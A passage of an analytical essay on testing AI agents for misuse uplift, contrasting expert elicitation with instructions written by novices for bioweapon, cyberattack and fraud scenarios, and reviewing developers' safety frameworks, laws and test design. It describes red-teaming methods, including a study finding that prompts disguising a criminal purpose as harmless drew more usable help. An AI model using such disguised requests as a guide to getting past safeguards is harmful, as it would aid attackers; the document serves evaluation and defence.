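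Novice tests also have trouble measuring very low success rates. By Kaur's figures, it takes 299 trials without a success to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and almost 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.01%. At a rate of 0.01%, 10,000 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A few hundred failed runs can therefore be reassuring if society can absorb the harm many times, but they are almost useless if the harm must never happen.

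Similar prompts also reduce how much information the runs provide. If an evaluator runs each of 12 wordings 25 times, and results within a wording have a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 88 independent ones.

All this favours expert elicitation as the first test for a catastrophic harm, but novices still matter. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people would deliberately start an epidemic. The model combines three types of people: about 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. For each type, Righetti estimated how many could make a virus, how many could carry out the rest of the plan and how many would try.

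Without help from AI, the estimated chance of such an epidemic was 0.15% a year. Righetti then assumed that AI could help people plan an attack and could raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus from 1% to 11%. With no new safeguards, the chance rose to 1.05% a year. The 90% ranges are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without AI's help and 0.15% to about 13% with it. Eleven reviewers, six specialists and five skilled forecasters, gave somewhat lower median estimates of 0.1% without AI's help and 0.6% with it.

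Multiplying out Righetti's central figures shows that trained biologists make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. Once AI helps everyone, their share falls to about a fifth, and people without their training account for almost nine-tenths of the added risk. A test that measures only how much AI helps trained biologists would therefore miss most of the increase.

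The increase depends on both ability and willingness. When Righetti changed only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When the only change was that one graduate in a million tried each year, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. With both changes, they exceeded 100,000.

An average also describes this kind of risk badly. Righetti's main estimates correspond to 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, but almost every year would have no deaths from such an attack, and a very rare one might have millions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. The increase in the annual probability of a catastrophe, from 0.15% to 1.05%, is probably easier to act on than the change in expected deaths.

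Novice instructions typed to an agent can't supply the success rates for this model, because much of the work is physical. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not significantly change how many novices completed the procedures. If someone has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of carrying out the laboratory work, perfect planning raises the overall chance only from 0.5% to 1%. Estimating biological risk therefore requires trials with people, at least until machines can do the laboratory work.

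Some cyberattacks are also rare and catastrophic, and an agent may be able to do nearly all the work of carrying them out. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would add about 1.2 attempts a year to disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power supplies, and that each success would cause $3 billion of harm. They set the success rate of these extra attempts at only 0.2%, because they expect AI to attract less skilled newcomers who mostly fail. The expected harm is therefore about $7 million a year. It would be about $2.2 billion a year at the 60% success rate they use for attacks on companies.

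They made that assumption for Mythos Preview. Newer models' success on UK AISI's hardest cyber range makes it harder to assume that newcomers would nearly always fail. But without a test of newcomers' own instructions, the right figure could be almost anywhere between 0.2% and 60%.

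## What do developers' frameworks and public rules require?

Testing instructions that novices write themselves could narrow the range between 0.2% and 60%, but developers' safety policies and public rules rarely call for such a test. The more specific documents call for strong elicitation, elicitation that matches a likely attacker, or both. They mostly leave the developer to decide what that means in practice.

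### How hard must testers try?

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI aims to measure the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract" from a model. Its testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. They also adjust their effort to the access users will have, for example by training the model further if OpenAI plans to publish the weights.

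These aims can conflict, because an unskilled attacker would not use the best available scaffold unless it came with a product. OpenAI favours strong elicitation and wants to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". It treats even that result as a lower bound, since scaffolds keep improving.

Other developers put more weight on the attacker's means. According to Zhang, Microsoft's policy calls for extrapolating the resources used in elicitation to "those available to actors". Meta's policy calls for modelling "competent, incentivized adversaries", taking account of their costs and their access to computing power and laboratories. The word "competent" points towards skilled testers rather than novices. Zhang also counts Anthropic among the developers that aim for realism, but the passage Zhang quotes concerns which attackers to consider, not how strongly to elicit.

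Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to elicitation that is both state-of-the-art and at least as good as what the relevant misuse actors could manage. The attacker's ability is therefore a minimum, so a developer worried about beginners could meet the requirement with expert testers alone.

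### Where novices appear

Zhang's survey covers the policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The table summarises how six of them describe attackers. Some descriptions come from passages about safeguards or model theft, not from the capability thresholds.

| Developer | Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background; experts; terrorists | Unilateral actors; professional hackers |
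| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree; expert-backed teams | No description |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled actors; experts with doctorates | Low-skilled actors; well-resourced experts |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced, highly skilled groups | Expert teams, as a yardstick for the model |
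| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person with undergraduate-level knowledge |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks describe people with little training when they cover biology, but not when they cover cyberattacks. The evidence on agents would suggest the opposite, since novices can leave most of a network intrusion to an agent but not the laboratory work. Anthropic's policy doesn't describe any cyber attacker, although the company has banned hundreds of accounts for malicious cyber activity.

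Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources rather than their skill. A rich amateur may know nothing about security, so an evaluator could use this description to set a budget but not to decide what an attacker would type.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber capability by removing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. This threshold doesn't depend on who the attacker is. The "Critical" threshold is much closer to a test with novice instructions, because a model can reach it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal". An evaluator who gave the agent a specialist's plan could not show that a model meets this condition.

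A model can also reach the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra met either condition. In September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold when given the right tools and access. Its explanation for this conclusion, in *Path to Astra* (2026), matches the condition about unknown flaws.

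Astra's system card calls it OpenAI's first model at the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026). Either condition is enough for that label, so the label does not show that Astra could carry out such attacks from a vague goal, and it is not a finding about novices. The label triggers the same duties whichever condition a model meets. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

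OpenAI may soon change these definitions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. A new version could report the two conditions separately, so that defenders would know whether to expect only attackers with the right tools or also people who have just a goal.

### A threshold about novices, tests by experts

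OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry depends on what a novice could do with the model's help, but much of the testing involves no novices. OpenAI describes evaluations, written by specialists, that test whether a model can supply critical information at each of five stages, from the first idea for a biological weapon to its release. These evaluations don't measure whether an untrained person could get that information from the model and use it correctly.

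Zhang cites the GPT-5 system card for its red-teaming by specialists, although the biological threshold that applied to GPT-5 concerned novices. Specialists are well placed to judge whether a model's advice is accurate, but they may find it hard to act like novices because they know which questions to ask and can spot a missing step.

When specialists get poor results with a model, that is usually reassuring about novices too, but not if the specialists judge the model's help by what it adds to their own knowledge. Someone with a doctorate may find advice trivial even though it is exactly what a beginner lacks.

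Expert judgement fits better for testing whether a model would help state weapons programmes, because those programmes employ specialists. Zhang reports that expert red-teaming of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suggested the model could speed up research but not produce truly novel insights. Anthropic still could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The experts' verdict would be much less informative about whether the model would help the science graduates covered by Anthropic's lower threshold.

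Models' high scores on biology knowledge tests did not predict novices' success in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. According to Zhang, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

OpenAI's framework allows more direct evidence. When the standard evaluations leave doubt, its safety advisers can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies by outside evaluators. Novices could take part in such a study, but the framework does not require it.

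OpenAI reduces the danger of the mismatch by being cautious. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document covering its legal duties, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Overestimating what novices could do then leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones.

### What the law adds

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

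The lower figures make novices more relevant, because a novice is much more likely to cause a billion dollars of damage than hundreds of billions. Evidence about novices could therefore matter under the legal definition even where it hardly matters under the company's own. The newer document also mentions attackers where the older one doesn't. Its middle tier for cyber risk repeats most of the High threshold but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A small organisation could still consist of skilled criminals, so this wording does not settle how testers should instruct the agent.

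California's law requires large developers to publish a framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would be easy to recognise if a developer had promised to test every model with ten novice prompts, but not if it had promised "appropriate" elicitation, so the law may give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

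Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency about such risks and have not prescribed technical methods. The United States may be going further. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Secrecy could prevent developers from training models on the test tasks, but outsiders might then be unable to learn whether the testers wrote instructions as experts or novices would.

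A standard that specified only the tasks might not last long. Constantin reports that, according to a founder of the security company Armadin, the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Rules about how to instruct the agent would probably last longer, because evaluators could keep them when replacing the tasks.

### Grades for the promises

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve developers' policies on 65 weighted criteria. One criterion is whether a developer gives reasons to think its elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

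The totals combine elicitation with other topics, such as security, audits and the role of the board, so Anthropic's first place doesn't show that it matches its tests to attackers better than others do. The raters also assessed only whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A developer could earn credit for promising to match its tests to attackers, even if it then chose an unrealistic attacker.

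All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, often because their policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Better elicitation would not fix this. If a test showed that novices succeed 5% of the time, a developer without a stated tolerance would have no rule for deciding whether 5% is too high.

### Fixing the effort in advance

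Zhang proposes that developers describe their attackers in a standard form before testing and let that description determine how testers elicit the agent's capabilities. Zhang drew the form's six attributes from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and each attribute has four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it would affect in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
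| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Achieves things thought impossible | Prompting, scaffolds and further training |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Mastery | Subtasks that testers supply in advance |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Number of testers and sessions |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | Software and equipment |
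| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Budget |
| Time | Under a day | More than six months | Length of the test |

Testers might use only prompts to represent an attacker in the lowest technical tier. For an attacker in the fourth tier, who can alter a model's weights, they might also train the model further, improve the prompts systematically and build elaborate scaffolds. The developer would register these choices before the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial.

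Advance registration would stop a developer from choosing weak elicitation after seeing an alarming result, or strong elicitation after an unremarkable one. It would also make different companies' tests easier to compare. Zhang points to ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, where six agencies each chose their own attributes and produced ratings that correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71. Under the proposal, developers would publish their attacker profiles, report in each system card how the tests addressed all six attributes, and submit both to an outside auditor. A public registry would then show which kinds of attacker nobody had tested for.

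A developer whose policy used the form could hardly leave novices out by accident, but could still do so on purpose, since Zhang does not say which attackers a developer must consider. The six attributes allow 12,500 combinations (5⁵ × 4), far too many to test, so someone has to pick a few.

The tiers may also be hard to apply consistently. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a graduate microbiologist with minimal experience of AI beyond consumer products. That description fits the lowest technical tier, but Zhang places the person in the second, which is for people who run and control their own models. The choice of tier would change the test, because someone using a company's chatbot faces its safeguards, while someone running an open-weight model can remove that model's safeguards.

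Zhang gives examples of matching elicitation only for the lowest and fourth technical tiers, and has not tested whether these examples resemble what real attackers in those tiers do. Under the suggestion about prior knowledge, testers would give the agent the subtasks that an attacker already understands, so that it doesn't fail at a step where the attacker needs no help. If those subtasks include facts about the particular target, they become hints to the answer.

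The developers whose models are easiest to misuse may be the least likely to take part. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little about the attackers they consider. BabidiGhost's agent ran on a DeepSeek model.

Ready-made agents are probably the biggest problem for the proposal. Zhang reserves the third technical tier for attackers who can connect a model to outside tools and direct long autonomous tasks. Anyone who installs Claude Code gets much of that ability without building it. A developer could follow the scheme, test lowest-tier attackers with a plain chat window, and seriously underestimate them. The profile would have to record the tools attackers can obtain as well as those they can build, and developers would need to revise it whenever a popular product gained a new feature.

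## How would a test with novice instructions be built?

An attacker profile like Zhang's can set the budget, time and tools for a test, but evaluators still need messages to send the agent. They can get these from recruited novices, logs of real use, experts imitating novices, or a second language model playing the operator. Each source has weaknesses, so a good test would probably combine them.

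### Where the messages come from

Recruited novices give the most direct evidence of what beginners would type. An evaluator could describe a situation in everyday words and ask each person what they would tell the agent to do. The recruits wouldn't need to use the agent, so this would take much less of their time than a full uplift trial. Recruiting for such trials is laborious. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that, for one trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, organisers invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and vetting left 527 usable teams.

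However, recruits may not resemble criminals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* expects most trials to use college students, who are already motivated and familiar with AI, and suggests paying them in a way that imitates an attacker's motivation. Online crowdworkers are easier to find, but some researchers interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) consider results from such groups less relevant. This drawback matters less if the evaluator only wants to know how ordinary people word a request.

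Logs record what people type when they want a result. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions with programming agents, containing more than 229,000 prompts. One type of user in the paper, the "vague requester", leaves out details and lets the agent decide. Those sessions could help evaluators imitate a novice's style, but they come from software developers who chose to share their logs and mostly wanted help with programming.

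People's habits also differ between products. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) analysed 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming software. They found that the mix and order of requests differed visibly from those in three public collections, so they advise benchmark designers to state which users they have in mind.

Researchers who take prompts from logs must also separate the person's words from text added by the agent. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the complete requests that programming agents send to their models. A 21-character test message made up less than 0.1% of each request. A researcher who relied on the "user" label could mistake some of the agent's text for the person's.

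UK AISI has used experts to imitate criminals with different levels of skill. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a risk model that divides a fraud into six stages, from planning to scaling up. Its scenarios cover romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each scenario has three versions: one for a lone criminal with few technical skills, one for a lone criminal with technical knowledge, and one for an organised group. Each conversation used 12 fixed prompts, with an opening question and a follow-up for each of the six stages. Police and policy officials checked the prompt sequences in workshops and suggested ways to make them more realistic.

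The type of criminal hardly affected how usable the models' answers were. In the researchers' statistical model, the effects of criminal type spanned 0.35, compared with 4.82 for the choice of language model. Mai and colleagues conclude that models respond mainly to the requested act, not to the sophistication of the person asking. The requests may instead have been too alike, because all three types of criminal followed the same six-stage plan. A real beginner might not think to ask about some of those stages.

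A second model can play the operator as often as the evaluator likes, but it tends to make the agent's job too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which cooperated more and gave more details at once. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In a small follow-up, a prompt based on these findings made one simulator less realistic overall.

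*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. An overly helpful simulated novice would make the elicitation gap look too small.

A reasonable compromise would be to use recruits' own opening messages, check their style against logs, and let a model write only the later replies. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the main conclusions hold.

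### A precedent from software

*Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, rewrote programming tasks from existing benchmarks as user-style requests, using patterns from developers' real conversations. However, Kim, Gwon and colleagues point out in *RealSWE* (2026) that the rewriting changed several features of each task at once, which makes it hard to tell which feature affected the agents' scores.

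Kim and colleagues therefore separated content from style. They compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat with the problem statements in two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to real software. Of the real requests, 88% contained only the problem, sometimes with a little context, compared with 7% of the benchmark's statements. They then sorted the sentences of each benchmark task into categories, such as the fault, the desired behaviour and the steps that reproduce the fault. This let them create several versions of each of 381 tasks, with the same code and correct solution but different information.

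Realistic requests lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models. Casual wording alone made no significant difference. In a closer analysis of four models, success rates on repairs fell by about 8 percentage points when the request did not describe the desired behaviour. Leaving out the reproduction steps and details of the user's system had no consistent effect.

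This suggests that in cyberattack tests, slang and spelling mistakes matter less than whether the operator says what the agent should achieve. The size of the drop may be quite different, because an agent repairing software can read the whole program, while an attacker has to discover the network. The seven models also did not include the strongest available.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

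Running the same tasks in several versions lets the evaluator separate most of the seven things an operator supplies. Each row of this table adds to the row above it.

| Version | What the operator adds |
|---|---|
| Novice | A beginner's opening message, typed into a ready-made agent, with one attempt |
| Clear goal | A precise goal and a simple way to tell when the agent has reached it |
| General advice | A brief on how to carry out an intrusion, including the usual stages |
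| Specialist tools | Security software and a custom scaffold |
| Full expert | Several attempts, with a specialist who reviews each one |

The test provides the level of detail about the target that the threat model allows. That information, the AI model, and the token limit for each attempt stay the same throughout.

The general-advice version measures expert skill without hints about the answers. To keep them out, a specialist could write the brief before seeing any of the tasks, and the evaluator could use the same text for every task. The brief then couldn't, for example, name the vulnerable machine in a particular task. In the full-expert version, the reviewer may suggest a change of approach but must not know the solution.

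Adding ingredients in a fixed order has a drawback, because advice might help more once the agent has specialist tools. An evaluator with enough money could also test the tools without the advice. For this reason, Kim and colleagues tried other combinations of information, and their main results held.

Beginners may also give bad advice. *XYEval* (2026) replaces users' suggestions in software tasks with misleading ones but leaves the problem description unchanged. A similar change to an attack task would test whether an agent can recover from its operator's wrong guess. The decoys in AgentLSD came from the target, not the operator.

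### Letting the operator reply

To isolate the effect of wording, Mai and colleagues kept their prompts fixed regardless of how the model answered. But an operator with a fixed script can't answer the model's questions or report errors. Slinko and colleagues note that fixed messages can be repeated exactly, while a simulated user who reacts to the model introduces the designers' assumptions and makes results more variable. In their experiment with fixed messages, splitting 700 software tasks into several steps roughly doubled the cost without consistently changing the success rate.

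The evaluator could let the operator reply to the agent, but only in ways that require no security knowledge, such as approving a plan or pasting an error message. The operator would see only what a beginner would see on the screen, and could use a technical term only after the agent had used it. Software could check most of these restrictions. The operator could then learn from the agent, as some players did in the university competition, without contributing outside expertise.

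Evaluators also need to limit the number of messages. About half of the JetBrains sessions contained a single message and nine in ten contained eight or fewer, but the attacker BabidiGhost averaged 200 orders a day. Evaluators could report the success rate after one message, eight messages and a much larger number to show how much persistence helps.

### Counting refusals

Safeguards may react differently to a beginner's blunt request and a specialist's brief. Mai and colleagues compared prompts that stated a criminal purpose with prompts that asked for the same information but gave a harmless reason. Responses to the identity-theft prompts, which were the most technical, averaged 1.17 on a six-point scale for usable help when the prompt stated a criminal purpose and 1.89 when it gave a harmless reason. The difference was smaller for the other two kinds of fraud.

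The lowest score on that scale covers both refusals and missing answers, so a low average doesn't show whether a model lacked the knowledge or declined to share it. An agent test should separately record successes, refusals and real attempts that failed. It should also record when each refusal happened, since an agent can stop partway through an attack.

If an agent given novice instructions succeeds at 12 of 50 tasks, fails at 18 and refuses 20, it has succeeded at 24% of all the tasks and 40% of those it attempted. Neither figure shows what the agent could do without safeguards, because the refused tasks may have been unusually easy or hard. The evaluator should therefore compare the novice and expert protocols with safeguards off, then repeat the test with safeguards on to see how well they stop beginners.

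### Who decides whether the attack worked?

A novice may stop too early or believe a false report. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people's judgments often differed from the scores given by the benchmark's software. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the software scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. The people weren't necessarily wrong, because the software could reject valid alternative solutions.

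In an attack test, software should check after every message whether the agent has reached the goal, without showing the result to the agent or the operator. The operator should decide when to stop. If the operator accepts a false claim of success, the run counts as a failure, even if the agent might have succeeded with more time. If the agent obtains the customer records but the operator doesn't notice, the evaluator should report that result separately, because the company has still suffered a breach.

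Novices differ in how much they trust an agent. The evaluator could simulate one novice who believes every claim of success and another who asks to see the stolen file. Comparing them would show how much a novice gains from a check that needs no training.

### A worked example with 50 tasks

Suppose the evaluator runs 50 tasks under both protocols, with safeguards off, and gets one result per task from each. These numbers are invented.

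| | Novice instructions succeed | Novice instructions fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert elicitation succeeds | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Expert elicitation fails | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 19 | 31 | 50 |

Expert elicitation succeeds on 60% of the tasks and novice instructions on 38%, so the elicitation gap is 22 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each task. Here that difference is 1 if only the expert protocol succeeds, −1 if only the novice protocol does, and 0 otherwise.

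average difference = (14 − 3) ÷ 50 = 0.22

standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ number of tasks) = √(0.298 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.077

95% interval = 0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.077 ≈ 0.07 to 0.37

The gap on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 7 to 37 points. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the interval would be wider, about 3 to 41 points.

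Some of this uncertainty comes from luck in individual runs and some from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that luck usually contributes more than the choice of questions when researchers compare two models on the same questions. If luck accounted for two-thirds of the variance here, running every task five times would narrow the interval from 15 points on either side to about 10. Even unlimited runs would leave about 9 points, because the test would still have only 50 tasks.

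Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks an evaluator needs. With the variance in this example and one result per task, 50 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 22 points. The same chance of detecting a 10-point gap would take about 230 tasks, or 110 with five repeats per task.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks on the same practice network may succeed or fail together. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by keeping all the wordings of a question together when it estimates uncertainty. It also compares two samples from the same model, whose differences must be noise. An evaluator could make the same comparison by running the novice version twice.

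### What the test would cost

With 50 tasks and five repeats, the first four versions in the design need 1,000 runs. If the full-expert version allows five attempts at each task, it needs another 1,250. At UK AISI's average of about $10 for runs of up to 50 million tokens, all 2,250 runs would cost about $22,500. The total could reach $45,000 if longer conversations doubled the cost, as splitting the tasks did for Slinko and colleagues.

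Staff time may cost more than the computing. At half an hour each, a specialist would need 625 hours to review the 1,250 expert attempts. The novice version needs no such review, so a developer that already pays for expert elicitation could add it fairly cheaply. Full studies with people can be much more expensive. A researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, which was estimated to cost $300,000.

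### What a public report should disclose

The test report should give readers enough information to judge which attackers a score applies to. It should describe the imagined novice, identify who wrote the messages, and name the agent product, its tools and its budget. It should also state the number of messages and attempts, whether safeguards were on, and how the operator decided to stop. Zhang adds that evaluators should justify how the test environment matches the attacker's resources.

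For each version, the report should give the success rate, the refusals, the number of tasks and the standard error. It should also include the table of paired results, so that others can recalculate the gap and its uncertainty. If a model played the operator, the report should compare its behaviour with that of real people.

Evaluators should keep some material private. Mai and colleagues share their prompts, detailed scoring rules and code only with verified researchers. A beginner's opening message is usually safer to publish than an expert's brief because it contains no method. But if evaluators published all the messages, developers could train their models on them, so it would be better to publish a sample and keep the rest for testing later models.
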